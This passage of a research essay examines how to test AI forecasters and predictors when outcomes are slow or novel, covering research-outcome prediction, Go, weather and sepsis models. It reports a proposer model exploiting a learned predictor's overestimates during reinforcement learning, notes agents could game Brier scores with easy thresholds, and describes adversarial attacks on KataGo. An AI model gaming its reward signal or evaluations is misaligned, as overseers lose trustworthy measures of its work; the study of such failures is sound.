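The Forecasting Research Institute values market questions because they often require judgement about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that many are not novel. Two of the institute's examples are whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July will be the warmest on record, and statistics can largely answer both. Success on such questions is weak evidence that a system can judge something new, such as a coral that nobody has tried before.

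The forecasts scored so far also have short horizons. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

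Even for people, there is little evidence about how accurate longer-range forecasts are. In 2022, superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics in a tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. If the groups disagree about the next century, their accuracy over those three years gives little reason to trust one group's forecasts over the other's.

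The charity's question also differs from most of these because it is conditional. The charity wants to know what will happen to the reef if it pays for the restocking. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Newer systems may well be better, and the institute was working on another test.

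Conditional forecasts also don't necessarily measure the effect of a decision. Suppose charities mostly fund restocking on reefs that were already recovering. A model could correctly forecast that 80% of funded reefs will be healthy, even if the money makes no difference. The forecast would score well, but a charity that relied on it could still waste its money.

### Consistency before the answer arrives

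Some errors are detectable without waiting for an outcome. Paleka and colleagues developed consistency checks for language-model forecasters, which compare forecasts of logically related events. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and gives its negation 55%, the two forecasts can't both be right, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. Let q be the event's true probability. The two errors add up to

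|0.60 − q| + |0.55 − (1 − q)|,

which is at least 0.15 whatever q is. The model would also lose money by betting on its own forecasts. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens and 55 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. One ticket always pays, so it would spend $1.15 to receive $1.

If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening, it passes the consistency check. Both forecasts are still wrong if the event's true chance is 10%. Contrast-consistent search relies on a similar check and has the same weakness.

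Other consistency checks can catch more errors. A reef's chance of dying within ten years can't exceed its chance of dying within thirty, and the chance that two reefs both survive can't exceed the chance that either one does. The charity could run these checks now, and a model that failed them badly would have some wrong forecasts. But a model that overestimates every reef's chance of survival by a similar amount could pass them all.

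## Forecasts of research results, made before the experiment is run

Systems that forecast world events can often start from a market price, and many of their questions resemble thousands of earlier ones. An experiment that nobody has run has no market price, and if the researchers chose it well, its result isn't already in the literature. Running it may take weeks of work and a lot of computing, so a model that could predict the result would be useful. But someone willing to pay for the experiment can get the answer in days or months, whereas the charity has to wait thirty years. This lets researchers record a model's predictions about new methods, run the experiments and score the predictions. Most of these tests concern AI research, where a computer can run the experiment and measure the result.

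### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could predict which of two competing methods from conference papers would do better on a set of benchmarks. Both methods in a pair came from results in the same paper, which makes the comparison fairer, and the method that won on more benchmarks counted as the right answer. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising earlier papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one idea published after June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff.

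The system judged 77% of the pairs correctly. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 judged 52% correctly, even with the same search tool. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that flipped a coin each time would score 25%. A model with consistent but uninformative preferences would score 50%. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on the same pairs raised its accuracy only from 45% to 54%, so the training data probably contain no easy shortcut.

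Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text. Five experts judged each pair in a sample of 45, and their majority vote was right about 22 pairs, or 49%. The system was right about 29, or 64%. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact would have given 27 correct answers. The sample is too small to measure the system's lead precisely. The system had also been trained on 6,000 pairs with answers. Few researchers ever get that much feedback on ideas other than their own, so Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise gives no reason to expect them to be good at this.

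Researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a system could do well on published ideas by favouring whichever looks newer. Wen and colleagues checked this and found similar accuracy whether the newer idea had won or lost. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also made little difference. Hints in the descriptions are harder to rule out. A language model wrote them from papers that also reported the results, and although it was told to leave the results out, it may have described the winners more favourably.

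The researchers therefore tested the system on 35 ideas, some of them AI-generated, that other researchers had carried out but never released. It was 63.6% accurate. If the set gave about 35 comparisons, scores from guessing would have a standard deviation of more than 8 percentage points, so this result alone is weak evidence of skill. The lower score is also a reason not to expect 77% accuracy on ideas that haven't been through peer review.

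Much smaller models can learn the same task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas built from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. Models with 8 billion parameters scored 30% or less before fine-tuning, presumably because inconsistent answers counted as wrong here too. After fine-tuning, one reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that learned to write out its reasons before answering reached 71.4%.

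The main test used new ideas, but they came from the same field and years as the training ideas. Mule and colleagues therefore added 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results from 2024 or later. They also used the test set that Wen and colleagues had built independently. They report that the skill transferred to both sets and call the generalisation beyond NLP "non-trivial", which is a weaker claim than equal accuracy.

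### Choosing a training recipe

For *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran new experiments instead of using published results. They wrote programs that generate small artificial datasets, such as points on two interleaved spirals that a neural network has to tell apart. Each question describes a dataset and three recipes for training a network on it. The recipes may differ in architecture (how the network is built), optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network during training) or both. The researchers ran every recipe with ten random seeds and kept only questions where one recipe was clearly best, so the test leaves out the close calls that are common in real research.

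The leading models were right about 76% of the 500 questions, where guessing would give 33%. Ten human machine-learning researchers each answered 50 of the questions, averaging 51%, and the best of them got 66%. When Ren and colleagues varied the number of options, k, accuracy roughly followed

accuracy = a + (1 − a)/k,

as if a model knew the answer to a fraction a of the questions and guessed the rest. An accuracy of 76% with three options gives a = 0.64. With ten options, the same model would be right about 68% of the time.

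The models were much better at some comparisons than others. The leading ones were right 85–87% of the time when only the optimiser differed, but 58–61% when only the architecture differed. On architecture, GPT-6 Astra scored 38% and the best human scored 65%. The human score is probably based on about 17 questions, though, so a single answer changes it by 6 points.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the models adapt to a new situation, using pairs of questions with the same three recipes but different datasets. When the same recipe won on both datasets, the models were right 81–95% of the time. When changing the dataset changed the winner, their accuracy fell to 46–50%. A model that ignores the dataset and always picks the same recipe can score at most 50% on such pairs, because it can be right about only one of the two questions. The models changed their choice in only 6–23% of pairs.

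A model with this weakness could correctly predict which restocking methods usually work and still be wrong about a reef where the usual ranking is reversed. If such reefs were rare in the test, these errors would barely lower its overall accuracy.

Neither longer reasoning nor ten worked examples helped much. Ren and colleagues also wrote a fixed decision rule based on an estimate of how far each recipe's training steps would move the network. It answered about 78% of the questions correctly in tests during its development, so on this benchmark a good rule of thumb can do about as well as the best models.

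### Ratings before and after the work

Many studies of AI-generated research ideas have relied on reviewers' opinions of the proposals. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well such opinions hold up once the research is done. They recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, written either by another expert or by a language model. Each idea received reviewers' scores as a proposal and again after the work was done. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes in average scores.

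| Score | Change for model-written ideas | Change for expert-written ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The model's ideas scored higher for expected effectiveness when they were proposals, 6.00 compared with 4.83. After the experiments they scored lower, 4.13 compared with 4.78, though that difference is not statistically significant. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. Ideas were assigned to researchers at random, so the larger fall is unlikely to have happened because the model's ideas went to weaker researchers.

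Reviewers have to imagine how well a proposal will work, but they can look at the results of a finished project. The proposal scores are therefore subjective feedback, and here they favoured the wrong group.

Language models may be even more generous than human reviewers. According to *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026), *SoundnessBench* (Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that models have a strong bias towards approving research proposals. A model with this bias could still rank sound proposals above unsound ones.

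### Agents that forecast their own experiments

Kanke tested whether AI agents can judge experiments they devised themselves. He gave six models seven NLP papers, all first released in August or September 2026 so the agents would find little follow-up work to copy. Each model worked on each paper twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team, with separate copies acting as two proposers, a critic and a lead. Each attempt had to produce five small experiments. One attempt failed because the provider refused the request, and the other 83 produced 415 experiments.

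For each experiment, the agent first committed to a quantity to measure and a threshold the result had to pass. It then gave the probability that the result would pass and ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent, based on either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, tried to run each experiment in at most 45 minutes on a machine with one GPU. Of the 415 experiments, 412 produced a result.

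The attempts included the experiments the agents had ranked last. A laboratory that runs only its favourites cannot learn how the other experiments would have turned out, just as the managers never see how rejected candidates would have performed.

Kanke reran the code on a fresh machine to determine whether each result passed its threshold, which is an objective outcome. The agents' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192. His baseline forecast for each experiment was the pass rate from the other six papers, which scored 0.240. He also had a fresh copy of each model make forecasts from only the paper and the five proposals. The agents had searched the literature and could read the paper's code, but their scores were only 0.006 better than the copies', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse.

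The third column of the table is the Brier score that someone would get by forecasting the agent's actual pass rate for every experiment. For a pass rate p, this score is p(1 − p).

| Agent | Passed | Stating the pass rate every time | Agent's forecasts | Fresh copy's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.16 | 0.120 | 0.117 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.241 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.25 | 0.199 | 0.203 |
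| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.21 | 0.169 | 0.164 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.21 | 0.251 | 0.247 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.24 | 0.189 | 0.214 |

The third column averages about 0.22, so nearly half of the agents' improvement over the baseline could come from knowing how often their own experiments tend to pass. The rest requires an agent to tell which of its own experiments are more likely to pass. Five of the six models could do this to some extent, but GPT-6 Luna's forecasts were worse than a constant forecast would have been.

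The pass rates differ partly because some agents set themselves stricter tests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required a bound of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, while the others mostly used the estimate itself. A correct idea can fail a strict test. On one paper, four attempts tested the same hypothesis, and all three AI reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three attempts set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed. An agent could improve its Brier score by choosing tests that are nearly certain to pass or fail, but it would learn less from running them.

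The fresh copies may have done so well because each proposal had to be detailed enough for another agent to carry out, and so contained much of what the proposer knew. Averaging the forecasts of all six models that had read only the paper and proposals gave 0.179, slightly better than the agents themselves. Among the agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low on average and the other four models gave ones that were too high, whereas the coding agents that predicted their own success were uniformly overconfident.

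The agents' rankings were less impressive. Three AI auditors ranked each set of five experiments by research value after seeing the results. The agent's first choice matched the auditors' in 38% of cases, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. The agent's choice was only 3 percentage points better (confidence interval −8 to +15), and the two were the same experiment in 47% of cases.

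Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first. Kanke had each model list ten follow-ups from the paper alone, and 61% of the experiments agents wrote first matched something on these lists, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth. The auditors also preferred obvious follow-ups, so some of the agreement may reflect a preference the models share. The AI evaluators judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way.

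All of these quality labels came from language models, and the study had no human baseline. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models that proposed experiments, and those two had written the code for every experiment. In an early check, the auditors caught eight of ten defects that another model had planted. They agreed moderately about research value but poorly about whether the work had followed the proposal. The forecast scores are firmer evidence than the rankings because the study checked each forecast against a measured number.

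### Research with results coming in

Kanke's agents had to commit to all five experiments before seeing any results, but researchers usually learn from one experiment before designing the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) studied this step-by-step kind of research on eight unpublished AI problems. A model or a human expert describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the score. This repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on one graphics processor or 120 hours have passed.

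The researchers recruited 24 experts and took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it beat the experts' best attempts on average, but the margin is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

That is good evidence of skill on new problems, but the model got a score after each successful experiment. To see how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method on four tasks and described the goal only in general terms. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts in the human baseline could see their scores, so the lower figures don't show that the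 models would lose to experts working under the same conditions.

Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that might resemble the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing. That data differed from the hidden dataset, so the results often predicted the real score poorly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction by itself. They showed models 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, along with the scores of earlier experiments from the same run, and asked them to predict the next score. They divided each error by the average change between successive scores in that run and capped the result at 2. For example, if scores had changed by 2 points on average, a prediction that was 1 point off would have an error of 0.5.

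Predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.61, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.56. A forecaster who knew each experiment's average result would still have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. The best models have an error of about 0.41, halfway between 0.61 and 0.21. They can predict quite a lot about an experiment before anyone runs it, but they had at least two results from the same run to work from.

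In another analysis, a language model compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the literature and found that all their essential components already existed. The same was true of the human submissions, most of which combined published components in new ways. This suggests that success on these problems is better evidence about judging new combinations than about judging something like a coral with no close precedent.

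### Why a predictor fails when a model trains against it

Wen and colleagues suggest that a system like theirs could serve as a reward for training models to produce better ideas, which would avoid the cost of running every experiment. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* that training a model to propose improvements to other language models might take 25,600 proposals. At 45 processor-hours for each real experiment, testing them all would cost more than $16 million.

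A predictor replaced most of the experiments. It is an unmodified copy of GPT-6 Sol with 100 real experimental records in its prompt, and it estimates how much each proposal would improve a language model. Reinforcement learning then trains a smaller model, the proposer, to make more proposals like those with high estimates.

An estimate can be high because the proposal is good or because the predictor has overestimated it. Suppose the charity's model scores 1,000 restocking plans that all have a 50% chance of success, and its errors are random with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 82%, so the model will overestimate the plan the charity would choose by about 32 percentage points, even if its estimates are unbiased across all 1,000 plans.

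Repeated training makes this worse. Lin and colleagues write the real average reward as

real reward = predicted reward + (real reward − predicted reward).

Training raises the first term on the right, but the training signal doesn't measure the second. If the second falls by more than the first rises, proposals get worse while their predicted rewards improve. Training also moves the proposer towards unusual proposals that the 100 records don't cover. The optimisation therefore causes a distribution shift in the predictor's inputs, even though the predictor stays the same.

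Lin and colleagues ran the proposals and checked how often the predictor put two of them in the right order. With the original 100 records, it was right 72% of the time after 16 training steps but only 37% after 128, which is worse than guessing.

In one case, the proposer suggested changing how much text a small language model processes before each training update. The predictor had no record of this change and predicted rewards between +0.7 and +1.25, but the real reward was about −1.46. The change appeared in about 30% of proposals for that family of models at the start and in 79% by step 64.

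The remedy is to run some real experiments during training. After steps 16, 40 and 64, Lin and colleagues tested the proposer's 31, 38 and 31 highest-rated proposals and added the results to the predictor's records. Seven proposals in the first round included the harmful change, and five of those made the model worse. The predicted reward for the change then fell to −1.66, and by step 64 it appeared in only 8% of the proposals.

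With these updates, the predictor's pairwise accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. To check whether the new records were responsible, Lin and colleagues scored the same proposals from step 96 with both sets of records. The predictor was right 46% of the time with the old records and 61% with the new. The proposer trained this way also made better suggestions on average than GPT-6 Sol, even when GPT-6 Sol had 300 real records in its prompt.

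Running the most highly rated proposals worked better than running random ones. With the same total of 200 real experiments, the average improvement on held-out tasks for ordinary language models was 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text with the top-rated proposals and 10.8 with random ones. Overestimating a top-rated proposal does the most damage, because training is about to reinforce it.

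A correct result from one model can also mislead a predictor about other models. One randomly chosen experiment replaced part of a model's attention mechanism and happened to improve that model by 1.4%. The predictor began to reward the change, and by step 96 the change accounted for 53% of the proposals for held-out models of the same family, even though it made those models worse on average.

The charity could similarly run small trials of the few plans its model rates highest, but a plan that would fail only in its twentieth year would keep its high estimate.

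## Strong systems observed outside their training conditions

Lin and colleagues' proposer came to favour suggestions that their predictor overrated, although nobody had told it to look for the predictor's mistakes. Other researchers have deliberately looked for such mistakes in otherwise very strong systems. Their best-known target is a program that plays the board game Go and had learned from far better feedback than the charity could ever collect.

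### A Go program that loses to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control territory and capture the other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. After each game, the training procedure compares these estimates with the result, which the rules determine exactly. During play, KataGo also searches through possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a "visit", and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

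Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversarial program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo running at 4,096 search visits per move, although it loses to amateurs.

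The adversary wins by leading KataGo into building a cyclic group, a chain of stones that forms a loop, and then capturing it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes a game in which this took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the group with straightforward moves and won by a huge margin. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers the estimate only one move before the capture.

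More search helped only a little. With ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. The search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so a longer search can still be misled by the network's mistakes.

People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat virtually any opponent. In ordinary play, KataGo is still stronger than the best human. When the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played a newer version in July 2026, he received a two-stone head start. He won two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), and said afterwards that he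 couldn't be confident of doing so consistently.

### Why exact feedback was not enough

David Wu, who created KataGo, gave his explanation for its trouble with cyclic groups in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an article about later attacks. Fights between large groups of stones are common in self-play, so the network learns to judge them reasonably well. Cyclic groups are rare and vary in many ways, such as the size of the loop, the space inside it and whether the stones it encloses can survive. The network's skill with ordinary groups does not seem to carry over to cyclic ones, and self-play provides too few examples for it to learn them separately.

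Another attack exploits a rule that bans moves recreating an earlier position. The rule almost never affects which move is best, but it does in one unusual sequence, where KataGo gives away two stones and the rule then forbids it to recapture. Wu found that the network's raw outputs for these positions didn't change when he changed the rule. His best guess is that the network had overgeneralised from the many games in which a similar shape was harmless.

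In both cases, any such position that came up in training received a correct result at the end of the game, but too few of them came up. A program that trains against itself also influences which positions it sees, because two copies with the same habits will seldom lead each other into situations those habits avoid.

### Attempts to repair the program

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where it was under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against one of the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

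Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to beat later KataGo networks, which had trained on more of these positions. They also built two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the second, they replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches of neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

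| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
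| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, and the other figures come from Tseng and colleagues. The defences made attacks harder, as the separate attacker's 4% shows, but every defended program remained vulnerable to some version of the original idea. The vision transformer's result counts against the theory that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining candidate for the cause.

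Training protected KataGo against fixed attacks with little compute. After nine rounds, it lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had already met. The new attacks look to a person like minor variations on the old ones, and Tseng and colleagues say the defense is easy to explain to a novice. KataGo's network apparently did not learn the general idea from the examples, even though they came with correct results.

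The newest network in these tests is from May 2024, so later ones may be harder to beat. *David Wu on Building KataGo*, an undated Go Magic interview, lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

### What a successful attack says about ordinary use

The 97% is the success rate of an adversary trained solely to find a weakness in KataGo, so it does not estimate how often KataGo misjudges a position. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. A study that searches for failures can show that a failure exists and help explain it, but how often users will encounter it depends on how often the relevant situations arise.

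Ordinary use is also a poor way to rule out rare failures. If a program blunders in one ordinary game in 10,000, someone who watches 1,000 games has a 90% chance of seeing no blunder. When n independent games pass without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 1,000 games without a failure only rule out rates above about 0.3%. This limit applies only to games of the same kind as those observed.

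The reef proposal is safer than a game against an adversary because no opponent is trying to mislead the model. But the charity would use the model on a rare kind of case every time, whereas KataGo's users seldom saw a cyclic group.

### Withholding the strongest storms

Weather models allow a more controlled test because researchers can choose which events to leave out of the training data. A physics-based model uses equations for the movement of air, heat and water to calculate how the atmosphere will change. A learned model trains on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Feedback is plentiful because each prediction in training can be compared with the state recorded next.

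*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied events that are possible but so rare that the training data contain none. The researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version received all the data, and another received no tropical cyclones of Category 3, 4 or 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. Others lacked these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

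All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather. But the version trained without any strong cyclones did not extrapolate from weaker ones and could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. The versions trained without strong cyclones from a single ocean basin showed some skill at forecasting them there, so they had applied what they learned from strong storms elsewhere.

This experiment resembles the check the charity could make by training a model on reefs below 28°C and testing it on warmer ones. It has an advantage over the Go attacks because the versions differ only in the storms the researchers removed, so the missing storms must explain the difference in performance. Because the versions scored similarly on global weather, someone who compared only their average accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

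*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, examined a real storm that brought Dubai about twice the region's highest rainfall in the training data in April 2024. The learned model GraphCast forecast the storm accurately eight days ahead, while another, FuXi, predicted it but underestimated the rain. The researchers attribute GraphCast's success to having trained on comparable or stronger storms in other regions, and found no evidence that it had extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker storms.

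So an event can be unprecedented in one place and still resemble something in the training data. That is encouraging for predictions about a reef where the water will soon reach temperatures that already occur on reefs in another ocean. It helps less with a newly bred coral, because no one has recorded how it fares in any ocean.

### Record-breaking weather and newer models

Learned weather models also have trouble with extremes when none were removed from their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several learned models with the leading European physics-based model. The physics-based model had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models tended to predict temperatures that were not extreme enough, and their errors were larger when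 the weather broke the old record by a wider margin.

The physics-based model probably does better because its equations still hold when the temperature passes an old record. Those equations come from evidence other than past heatwaves, so they are the kind of prior knowledge that, according to the theorems, has to supplement the data.

An event can also be unusual without being especially strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather, a learned model, predicted tracks better than physics-based models on average, because most cyclones don't turn suddenly. It did worse on the rare storms that did, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

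Newer models may have narrowed the gap. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three learned models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. Unlike the models in the earlier studies, they produce a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that a quantity such as wind speed will be at most x, and y is its actual value. The bracket equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The CRPS therefore adds up a Brier score for every possible threshold, and lower is better. Both of the operational models in the test improved on the European physics-based ensemble, and their relative improvement was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

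That result doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' finding. The new models had strong cyclones in their training data, and the test measured how well they forecast other cyclones. A model can forecast severe storms well because it was trained on many of them, and still be unable to forecast a storm more severe than any in its training data.

The training data can also be inaccurate. Learned weather models usually train on a reanalysis, which combines old observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct past weather. The most common one, ERA5, has a grid too coarse to capture the core of an intense cyclone, so it tends to understate the strongest winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found that the operational models' storm intensities still had a distribution close to ERA5's, even after developers had trained the models further on higher-resolution data. Training on ERA5 provided immediate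 and plentiful feedback, but the labels for the strongest storms were too low.

### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from the medical-records company Epic that calculates each patient's risk throughout their stay. The first version was a regression that used the same fixed coefficients in every hospital.

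In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC there was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total.

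Differences between hospitals and in how researchers define sepsis probably each explain part of the drop. The model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluations outside Epic found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. This range covers only hospitals with published evaluations, so it shows that the model could fail badly, but not at what share of hospitals it did.

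Epic released a second version in November 2022. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, this version trains on each hospital's own data, which directly addresses differences between hospitals. It also uses a more flexible model, an ensemble of decision trees, and a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, much better than in Michigan, but the study can't isolate the effect of local training because so much else had changed.

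Even so, performance varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were false alarms. Good discrimination doesn't prevent this when a condition is rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that a model flags 40 of them along with 10% of the other 950. Only about 30% of its 135 alerts are then correct. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients before relying on it.

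### When treatment changes the answer

A hospital that checks its model against patients' records can still get misleading feedback, because doctors act on the predictions. Let T be 1 if a patient receives early treatment and 0 otherwise. For patients with signs X, the recorded risk of death is

P(death | X) = P(T = 1 | X) · P(death | X, T = 1) + P(T = 0 | X) · P(death | X, T = 0).

Suppose that among patients with a certain set of signs, 10% die with early treatment and 40% die without it. Doctors initially treat 20% of these patients early, regardless of their other characteristics. The recorded death rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%, and a model trained on these records correctly predicts 34%. The hospital then installs the model, and its alerts lead doctors to treat 90% of such patients early. The recorded death rate falls to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%.

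The model has saved lives, but in doing so it caused a concept shift that makes it badly overconfident on the new records. If its developers retrain it on those records, it will learn a risk of 13% and may stop raising the alert. Doctors might then go back to treating 20% of these patients early, and the risk would return to 34%.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the system to decide who could safely go home would have sent home some of the people who most needed care. More records from the same hospitals would have reinforced the error, because those patients would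 have been treated under the same policy.

Sepsis models can also base their scores on what doctors have already done. Epic's second version uses the medicines and procedures a patient has had as inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise a model's score, which will then look accurate even though the doctor learns nothing new from it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the first version was much worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised the problem.

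The sepsis label can also depend on what doctors do. Computerised versions of the current definition usually treat an infection as suspected only if someone has ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. A patient whose infection nobody noticed may therefore be labelled as not having sepsis, and a model that flags that patient is scored as raising a false alarm.

The charity's records could have all of these faults. Perhaps conservationists gave extra care to the reefs that looked most vulnerable, shading them during heatwaves and removing predators. If the care worked, a model would learn that signs of weakness predict survival. To find out how the reefs would have fared without help, conservationists would have to leave some of them alone, preferably chosen at random. No ethical doctor would agree to leave sepsis patients untreated, but hospitals can at least randomise whether doctors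 see the alert.

### Unfamiliar games that a player can explore

ARC-AGI-3 tests novelty more directly, with interactive games that people designed to be unlike anything a player has seen before. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the organisation behind the benchmark, says that earlier versions tested reasoning about fixed puzzles. In the new version, the player has to act without being told the rules or the goal, so it must find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. People can solve all of the games.

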